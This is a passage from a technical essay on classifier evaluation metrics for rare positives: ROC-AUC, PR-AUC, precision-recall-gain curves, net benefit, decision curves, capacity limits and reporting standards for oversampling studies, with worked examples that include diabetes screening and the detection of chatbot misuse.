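Another of their experiments, however, shows that ROC-AUC can rise for a related reason. They added negatives to the test data for a program that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. When they drew the extra negatives at random, ROC-AUC stayed the same and PR-AUC fell. When they added only copies of the lowest-scoring negative, ROC-AUC rose and PR-AUC stayed the same.

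Suppose 9,010 easy negatives, all scoring below every positive, are added to the original 990 for Models A and B. Model A still has 270 misordered pairs, but now out of 100,000, so its ROC-AUC rises from 0.973 to 0.997. Model B's rises from 0.981 to 0.998. Neither PR-AUC changes. Real datasets with very rare positives often contain many such easy negatives, which may be why people associate high ROC-AUCs with rarity. Richardson and colleagues reply that the task has become easier. That is true on average, but the difficult cases are as hard to separate as before.

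ROC-AUC does not depend on prevalence if the score distribution within each class stays the same, but it does depend on how many negatives are easy. Once these effects are separated, there is little factual disagreement, and the remaining dispute is over whether a summary should describe the classifier or its results in one population, and whether errors near the top of the ranking should count for more. When researchers use the same test cases to compare classifiers trained with and without oversampling, prevalence is identical for both, so only the weighting of errors matters.

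### Chance levels and the choice of positive class

Comparing PR-AUCs from different populations is much harder, because the chance level equals the prevalence. Dividing by the chance level does not solve this, because a perfect classifier scores 100 times the chance level at 1% prevalence but only 7.2 times at the CDC survey's 13.9%. Richardson and colleagues tried dividing by the chance level, subtracting it, and rescaling so that chance scored 0 and a perfect classifier scored 1. The results still changed with prevalence, by amounts that depended on the classifier.

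PR-AUC also depends on which class is positive. *Survival prediction of patients with sepsis* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) reported a PR-AUC of 0.966 for a model that used only age, sex and the number of septic episodes. Survival was the positive class, and patients survived in 92.65% of the 110,204 hospital admissions, so a random ranking would score about 0.93. The model's ROC-AUC was 0.701, and it would be the same if death were the positive class.

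At the default threshold, the model found 81% of the deaths, but only 11% of the patients it predicted would die did. A PR-AUC for deaths would have a chance level of 0.07 and would give a very different impression. A reader who sees only "PR-AUC 0.97" can't tell that it measures how well the model finds survivors.

### Few positives, tied scores and software

PR-AUC is an average over positives, so it is noisy when there are few of them. The yeast test set that Imani and colleagues used had six positives and 440 negatives. If the top-ranked case is positive and the next is negative, swapping them lowers PR-AUC by 0.083 but ROC-AUC by only 0.0004. Logistic regression with SVM-SMOTE, one of the best combinations on these data, had a 95% interval for PR-AUC of 0.71 to 0.93. XGBoost without oversampling had the highest ROC-AUC of all 20 combinations and the lowest PR-AUC, but a few proteins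 could have produced this conflict.

PR-AUC also depends on the software used to compute it. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) examined ten tools used, by its estimate, in more than 3,000 published studies. The tools differ mainly in how they join the points of a precision-recall curve. Some use steps (average precision), some use straight lines, and others use a curve that averages over all possible orders of tied cases.

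The choice matters most when many cases have the same score. Suppose someone saves model B's decisions as 1 for the twelve flagged cases and 0 for the other 988. The precision-recall curve then has a point at 60% recall and 50% precision, and another at 100% recall and 1% precision.

| How the software joins the points | PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| Steps (average precision) | 0.30 |
| Average over all orders of tied cases | 0.31 |
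| Straight lines, starting from 100% precision | 0.55 |

The straight lines add area for high precision at low recall that the decisions never achieved. Chen and colleagues saw a similar spread with a real yes-or-no classifier for a type of immune cell. The ten tools gave six different PR-AUCs for it, between 0.416 and 0.684. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first or last depending on the tool. Most of the tools agreed on ROC-AUC.

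Scikit-learn's `average_precision_score` uses steps, but passing the curve's points to its general `auc` function joins them with straight lines. Straight lines can distort comparisons of oversampling if rebalancing changes the number of tied scores, because part of an apparent change in PR-AUC may then come from the ties. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to avoid straight lines and to report the tool, its version and its method.

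### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, object to PR-AUC on mathematical grounds. F1 is a harmonic mean, whereas PR-AUC is an ordinary average of precisions. They propose rescaling both axes, with *p* again standing for prevalence:

precision gain = (precision − *p*) / ((1 − *p*) × precision)

recall gain = (recall − *p*) / ((1 − *p*) × recall)

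A gain of 1 is perfect, and a gain of 0 means precision or recall no higher than the prevalence. Flagging every case has a precision gain of 0 at any prevalence, which gives the plot a fixed baseline. Points with the same F1 now lie on a straight line, and the area under the curve corresponds to an average F1 on the rescaled axis. Flach and Kull report experiments in which ordinary PR-AUC ranked models with a lower expected F1 above models with a higher one.

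Precision-recall-gain curves remove the effect of prevalence from only one axis. Precision gain simplifies to 1 − (false positive rate / recall), which does not involve prevalence, but recall gain still depends on it. With 1% positives, a recall of 10% already gives a recall gain of 0.91, so recall values below 10% take up 91% of the plot's width.

For models A and B, this means that the rank of the first positive nearly determines the result. Model A's first positive is at rank 1, and its area is above 0.999 despite the positive at rank 160. Model B's is at rank 6, and its area is about 0.75. An investigator who checks five cases would also prefer model A, but the measure hardly depends on where the other nine positives rank. It also trades misses against false alarms in the same way as F1.

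### Partial ROC-AUC

Richardson and colleagues recommend a different measure, partial ROC-AUC, for people who care about the top of the list. It counts only the area up to a chosen false positive rate, often 10%, and a standard correction rescales it so that chance is again 0.5. Like the full ROC-AUC, it does not depend on prevalence. In their antibody example, a modern program beat a simple baseline by 0.02 on the full ROC-AUC and by 0.07 on the partial one. Scikit-learn's ROC-AUC function has an option for it.

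Its weakness is that someone has to choose the cut-off, and the choice can decide the winner.

| Highest false positive rate counted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 100% (the full area) | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A 10% limit on the false positive rate still allows 99 false alarms among 990 negatives, about ten for every positive. Richardson and colleagues describe a researcher who can afford to test 100 antibodies out of 100,000, and they suggest the 10% version for choosing a model. If nearly all the antibodies are negatives, that limit allows about 10,000 false alarms, a hundred times the number the researcher can test, so a limit near 0.1% would fit the task better. Richardson and colleagues advise changing the customary limit only by factors of ten unless there is a very good reason, so that results from different datasets stay comparable.

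## Choosing and reporting metrics for screening

For a researcher who can test 100 antibodies, the useful figure is how many of the 100 highest-ranked antibodies bind to their target, not an area under a curve. Most screening programmes know a similar limit or goal, such as how many flagged cases they can follow up, what share of the positives they must find, or how many false alarms they would accept to find one more positive. Each of these requires a different metric, and the choice of metric can determine which of two models is better.

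| What the programme knows | What to compare | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can check 5 cases | Positives found | 5 | 0 |
| It can check 50 cases | Positives found | 8 | 9 |
| It must find 9 of the 10 positives | Cases to check | 80 | 50 |
| An extra positive is worth 4 false alarms | Positives minus 1/4 of the false alarms | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| An extra positive is worth 20 false alarms | Positives minus 1/20 of the false alarms | 6.40 | 6.95 |

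In the last two rows, each model flags the number of cases that gives it the best result. Model A does better if finding one more positive is worth fewer than nine false alarms, and model B does better if it is worth more.

### A fixed number of follow-ups

A programme that can check *k* cases should take the *k* highest-ranked ones and count the positives among them. When two models flag the same number of cases, the one that finds more positives has higher precision, recall and F1.

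Shifting the decision threshold doesn't change which cases are in the top *k*, so if an oversampled model finds more positives there, its ranking must have improved in that part of the list.

*Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (Fraiman and Fraiman, 2026) limits the share of cases that a classifier may flag and derives the rule that finds the most positives within that limit. The rule flags the cases with the highest ratio *f*(*x*)/*h*(*x*), the density of positives divided by the density of negatives, until it reaches the limit. This ratio ranks cases in the same order as their true probability of being positive, so an ideal classifier needs a new threshold but no new training data.

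They also propose a metric for classifiers that flag more cases than the programme can handle. It multiplies recall by the share of flags that staff can follow up, assuming that they pick at random. Model B flags twelve cases at the default threshold, so with five places its recall falls from 60% to 25%. Model A flags only three, so it keeps its recall of 30% but leaves two places unused. Lowering its threshold to fill them would raise its recall to 50%. Staff who can see the scores would start with the highest, which usually finds more true cases than picking at random, although model B's top five are all false alarms.

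Fraiman and Fraiman tested the approach on Taiwanese credit card records, which they resampled so that between 0.5% and 5% of clients defaulted. With 2% defaulters and capacity to review 6% of clients, a random forest with its threshold set to that capacity found about 30% of the defaulters. A forest at the default threshold found 0.16%, a difference they present as a 187-fold improvement. Most of that factor is due to the default threshold's poor performance. Among 10,000 clients, 200 of them defaulters, the adjusted forest would find about 60 defaulters and the default forest fewer than one. Reviewing 600 clients at random would find about 12, so the adjusted forest's gain over chance is about fivefold.

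SMOTE improved the random forest, but the forest with the capacity threshold still did better, and SMOTE barely helped a support vector machine. However, Fraiman and Fraiman describe matching the threshold to the capacity only for their own method, so their results don't show how an oversampled forest would do with the same number of flags.

They also argue for training with capacity in mind. One of their classifiers, *k*-nearest neighbours, scores a case by the classes of the most similar training cases. It found more positives when they chose the number of neighbours to maximise recall at capacity than when they chose it for accuracy and then adjusted the threshold. Accuracy is a poor target when positives are rare, so the gain may partly reflect a weak baseline. But anyone can tune a classifier this way, by choosing the settings that find the most positives among the highest-scoring validation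 cases, up to capacity.

If cases arrive one at a time, a programme can't rank them all before acting. Fraiman and Fraiman suggest a method that requires no retraining. The programme tracks the share of recent cases it flags, raises the threshold when that share exceeds capacity, and lowers it when the share is below capacity.

### A required recall

A programme that must reach a certain recall, perhaps because a regulation or contract requires it, should compare how many cases each model has to flag to reach that recall. Model A has the higher PR-AUC, but a programme that needs 90% recall would have to check 80 cases with A and 50 with B. Precision at that recall is 11% for A and 18% for B.

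Van Calster and colleagues object to such targets. The threshold needed to find at least 90% of cancers depends on the model and the prevalence, so this target, though it seems reasonable, has no fixed relation to the relative harm of missed cancers and false alarms. Going from eight positives to nine takes 39 more false alarms with model A and 19 with model B, although the ninth positive is worth the same with either model. A programme free to set its own target would do better to decide how many false alarms a positive is worth and let that determine recall.

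Recall targets are also hard to verify with few positives. If a classifier finds nine out of ten positives, the 95% interval for its true recall runs from about 55% to almost 100%. If it finds 90 out of 100, the interval runs from 82% to 95%. A threshold that only just reaches 90% recall on validation data will fall short on new cases about half the time, so a programme with a firm target needs a threshold that exceeds it in validation by some margin.

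### Putting a price on false alarms

Net benefit combines true positives and false alarms at an explicit exchange rate. Let *n* be the number of cases screened and *t* the threshold probability, the lowest probability at which a follow-up is worthwhile. Then:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The threshold probability *t* determines the weight on false alarms. Flagging a case whose probability is exactly *t* gives a true positive with probability *t* and a false alarm with probability 1 − *t*. At the threshold, the expected gain from flagging equals the expected loss, so a false alarm does *t*/(1 − *t*) times as much harm as a true positive does good. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. For him, missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

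Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare net benefit to the profit of an importer who earns in one currency and spends in another. Net benefit is expressed in units of true positives, so a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven positives per 100 people with no false alarms.

At the 10% threshold, the ovarian tumour model ADNEX has a net benefit of (414 − 164/9)/894, or 0.44. Giving every woman the more extensive operation would yield (434 − 460/9)/894, or 0.43. Using the model would spare 296 women an unnecessary operation but miss 20 cancers. Because this threshold counts nine unnecessary operations as equal to one missed cancer, the net gain is equivalent to finding about 13 more cancers.

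Doctors and patients may disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable per case found. Vickers and Elkin therefore introduced the decision curve in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), which plots net benefit against a range of threshold probabilities, usually with lines for flagging everyone and flagging no one. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for the ADNEX model between 5% and 40%, which means accepting between 19 and 1.5 false alarms per cancer found. Van Calster and colleagues report that the model did better than flagging everyone or flagging no one across this range.

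### Which diabetes classifier is better?

With gradient boosting on the CDC survey, CopulaSMOTE found 45 more cases per 1,000 people than SMOTE but raised 152 more false alarms, or about 3.4 per extra case. A programme that accepts more than that many false alarms per extra case should prefer the CopulaSMOTE classifier; one that accepts fewer should prefer the SMOTE classifier. The table gives net benefit in cases per 1,000 people, where flagging no one scores zero, calculated from the recall and F1 that Aich and colleagues report.

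| False alarms accepted per extra case | Threshold probability | SMOTE | CopulaSMOTE | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −20 | −127 | −721 |
| 2 | 33% | 21 | −10 | −291 |
| 3.4 | 23% | 38 | 38 | −114 |
| 9 | 10% | 53 | 81 | 44 |
| 30 | 3% | 59 | 99 | 111 |

If a programme will accept fewer than about 1.3 false alarms per case, neither classifier is worth using. If it will accept more than about 19, testing everyone is better than using either classifier at its default threshold. A programme might well accept nine false alarms per case if the follow-up is a cheap blood test, and the choice between these two classifiers would then be easy.

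The table omits an important competitor, gradient boosting trained on the original survey, with its threshold set at 10% for a programme that accepts nine false alarms per case. Chowdhury and colleagues' ROC-AUC of 0.83 for such a model allows a rough estimate of its performance. If the scores of people with and without diabetes followed two bell curves of equal width, the model would detect about 116 cases per 1,000 people and raise 298 false alarms. Its net benefit would be 83, against 81 for CopulaSMOTE. The estimate is too crude to show which is better, but it suggests that a programme could get the same result without adding synthetic records.

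Limited capacity can also reverse the choice of classifier. Suppose the programme can follow up only 144 people per 1,000, the number the SMOTE classifier flags. The CopulaSMOTE classifier flags 341, and a random 144 of them would include 45 people with diabetes, compared with 62 for SMOTE. Following up the highest-scoring 144 instead would avoid most of this loss. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, give formulas for the net benefit that remains under such limits, with examples such as an intensive care unit with only three free beds.

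### How oversampled scores lose net benefit

A decision curve uses the threshold probability both to decide which cases to flag and to weight false alarms. Net benefit is therefore sensitive to calibration, unlike ROC-AUC and PR-AUC.

The invented population of 10,000 used earlier for F1 shows how large this effect can be. With calibrated scores, a 10% threshold flags the three groups whose probabilities are 60%, 33% and 18%. They contain 1,038 positives and 2,462 negatives, so net benefit is 0.076. After balancing, even people with a real probability of 5.5% score 26%. The same threshold then flags everyone, and net benefit drops to 0.044, although the ranking hasn't changed.

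Real models can have the same conflict between ranking and calibration. A later paper on confidence intervals, also titled *Decision curve analysis*, describes two models for predicting prostate cancer. One had the higher ROC-AUC, 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated, so a clinic can't choose between them on ROC-AUC alone.

Expected cost is less sensitive to miscalibration than net benefit. It also weights each type of error, but it uses whichever cut-off on the scores gives the lowest expected cost. When Van Calster and colleagues applied it to ADNEX with a nine-to-one cost ratio, the best cut-off was 6% rather than 10%, because the model underestimated the women's risks. Expected cost suits a programme that will tune its own cut-off on local data, but net benefit is the better test if doctors will read the scores as probabilities.

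### Objections to net benefit

Vickers and colleagues argue that a model can't guide decisions if nobody knows the right threshold probability. For example, a predicted risk of 40% is of no use if no one can tell whether it is high enough for a biopsy. This argument is convincing for a programme that is about to adopt a classifier, but less so for researchers who compare oversampling methods on public datasets, where no decision follows. ROC-AUC, or results at several capacities, would serve those researchers better.

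Another objection is that published decision curves rarely include confidence intervals. Vickers and colleagues answer with the example of someone hurrying home who can take either of two buses. If past journeys averaged 30 minutes on one and 35 on the other, it makes sense to take the quicker bus even if the difference isn't statistically significant. This argument works when someone has to choose now between options that are otherwise equal. But a claim that an oversampling method improves classifiers in general is a prediction about other datasets, so readers need to know whether chance could explain the result. Vickers and colleagues accept that intervals can help in deciding whether more research is needed.

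In theory any gain in net benefit is worth having, but it should be large enough to justify any extra data or invasive test the model requires. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients one would put through a perfect test to find one true case. If the answer is 50, the test's harm per patient is equivalent to losing 1/50 of a true positive, so one should subtract 0.02 from its net benefit. Oversampling doesn't burden patients this way, but it adds work, and the scores may need recalibration afterwards.

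Van Calster and colleagues criticise F1 and PR-AUC for leaving out true negatives, but the formula for net benefit leaves them out too. They reply that the harm of a false alarm is already measured relative to a true negative, which is a fair defence. Unlike F1, net benefit also requires users to state how harmful they consider a false alarm.

Net benefit assumes that the thousandth false alarm does as much harm as the first. That may be wrong if staff who see mostly false alarms begin to take flags less seriously. A programme concerned about this can also set a minimum precision.

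### What current guidance recommends

Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 metrics for medical prediction models by two criteria. A metric should be proper, meaning that on average incorrect probabilities cannot score better than the correct ones. It should also measure either statistical performance or the value of decisions, and a measure of decision value should account for the costs of errors. Only F1 fails both criteria. PR-AUC meets the first but fails the second, because leaving out true negatives mixes the quality of the ranking with an unstated assumption about the costs of errors.

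Their recalibration of ADNEX illustrates the first criterion. Correcting the model's underestimated risks improved every metric that only correct probabilities can maximise. At the 10% threshold, however, recall rose but precision fell, and F1 and accuracy got markedly worse. Choosing between the two versions by F1 would therefore have meant keeping the original, which underestimated risk.

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) recommends reporting ROC-AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of how the predicted probabilities are distributed among positives and negatives. Precision and recall may accompany these but shouldn't replace them. An earlier version of the paper made the same recommendations.

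This guidance is for models that give doctors and patients a probability. A fraud team that reviews the top 200 payments each day uses only the order of the scores, so calibration matters less to it and precision among those 200 matters more. Van Calster and colleagues make no claims about tasks where true negatives are hard to define, such as finding lesions in a scan.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out what studies of clinical prediction models should report. Under its checklist, researchers should list and justify all their metrics and plots, for example those for discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, rather than report a single prescribed metric. Researchers who corrected for class imbalance should also explain why and how they did so, and whether they recalibrated the model or its predictions afterwards. A study that reports only F1 after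 SMOTE would omit much of this information.

### Precision at the prevalence in use

A test set often contains a larger share of positives than the population in which the classifier will work. To convert its results to another prevalence *p*, one can rearrange the earlier formula for precision, keeping the same recall *R* and false positive rate *F*. The number of true positives per false alarm is then:

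TP/FP = (*R*/*F*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose an AI company screens chatbot conversations for a kind of misuse found in one of every 10,000. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, so *R*/*F* is 190. Multiplying by the odds of misuse, 1/9,999, gives 0.019 true positives per false alarm, or a precision of 1.9%. Among a million conversations, the classifier would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones.

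| Prevalence | Precision of the same classifier |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 1.9% |

The conversion assumes that the test cases resemble those in real conversations. If the misuse in the test set is more blatant, recall in use will be lower than 95%.

When positives are this rare, even a small error in the estimated false positive rate matters. If the classifier raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless test conversations, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and its precision in use as low as 3%. The false positive rate would have to be below 0.01% for half of its flags to be correct at 95% recall. Confirming a rate that low would take at least tens of thousands of harmless conversations.

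A precision of 1.9% may still be good enough if the next check takes few resources. Suppose a slower, more careful classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate reviews the roughly 5,100 flagged conversations. It would pass about 86 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones to human reviewers, for a precision of 46% and a total recall of 86%. This assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to flag the same harmless conversations, the reviewers will see more false alarms.

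### Measuring recall when only flagged cases get checked

Precision is easy to monitor in use because staff learn whether each case they follow up was flagged correctly. Recall is much harder because the missed positives are among the cases that nobody looks at. If a company screening for harmful conversations treats every unflagged one as harmless, its measured recall will be 100%, however many harmful conversations the classifier misses.

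The obvious remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged cases, but the sample must be very large when positives are very rare. In the example, five harmful conversations remain among about 995,000 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 10,000 has only a 5% chance of including any of them. Finding none would be compatible with up to about 300 misses, so the company could conclude only that recall is at least 24%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, reviewers would have to check about 240,000 unflagged conversations and find no harmful ones.

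Most misses are probably just below the threshold, so sampling more heavily there makes better use of the reviewers' time. If reviewers check one in five conversations from that region, each harmful one they find counts as five misses. They still need to sample the rest of the list, and if they check one in 200 there, each harmful conversation they find adds 200 to the estimated number of misses, so the estimate can remain very uncertain.

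Reports from outside the classifier provide another check on recall. If users report 20 harmful conversations and the classifier had already flagged 17 of them, the estimated recall is 85%, with a 95% interval of roughly 62% to 97%. This estimate will be too high if conspicuous misuse is easier for both users and the classifier to detect.

Comparing the recall of two classifiers is easier than measuring the recall of either, because the comparison doesn't require knowing how many positives both missed. To test whether oversampling helps, suppose the original and oversampled models screen the same million conversations, and reviewers check everything that either one flags. If the original model finds 90 harmful conversations and the oversampled model finds 95, the oversampled model's recall is about 1.06 times as high (95/90). The unknown total number of harmful conversations is the same for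 both models, so it cancels out of the ratio.

The comparison fails if the labels come from an earlier classifier's flags. Any positive that only the new model finds would then count as a false alarm, giving the old model an unfair advantage. The CDC survey has a similar weakness, because it counts people with undiagnosed diabetes as negatives.

### What to report

F1, like PR-AUC, depends on which class is positive. In the Iraqi dataset that Aich and colleagues used, 844 of the 947 patients had diabetes, so patients without diabetes were the rare class. XGBoost with SMOTE had an F1 of 0.99 when diabetes was the positive class and 0.95 when the absence of diabetes was the positive class.

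A study of oversampling for screening should therefore give readers at least the following:

- **Prevalence.** State which class is positive, how many positives and negatives the training, validation and test data contain, and what prevalence to expect in use. Keep the test data at their original proportions.
- **Both curves.** Show the ROC and precision-recall curves for every model on the same test cases, with both areas. Name the software that calculated PR-AUC, and give the prevalence as its chance level.
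- **The threshold and how it was chosen.** Explain whether it is a default or comes from a capacity, a required recall, an exchange rate or a search for the best F1, and identify the data used to set it.
- **The confusion matrix.** Print all four counts at that threshold. Readers can then calculate precision, recall, F1 and net benefit for themselves, and convert precision to another prevalence.
- **The result that matches the decision.** Report positives found at the available capacity, cases flagged at the required recall, or net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds. Choosing this metric before seeing the results prevents a search for whichever one favours the new method.
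- **Calibration.** Include a calibration plot for the scores as they will be used, and describe any recalibration.
- **Intervals.** Give confidence intervals for each metric and for the differences between models. Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to have at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller class, and comparing the calibration of two models often takes more.
- **Verification.** Explain how the study established the truth about unflagged cases, or state that it didn't.
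- **Baselines.** Train the same classifier on the original data, and report it at the default threshold, with class weights and with a tuned threshold. Tune the threshold of the oversampled model in the same way.
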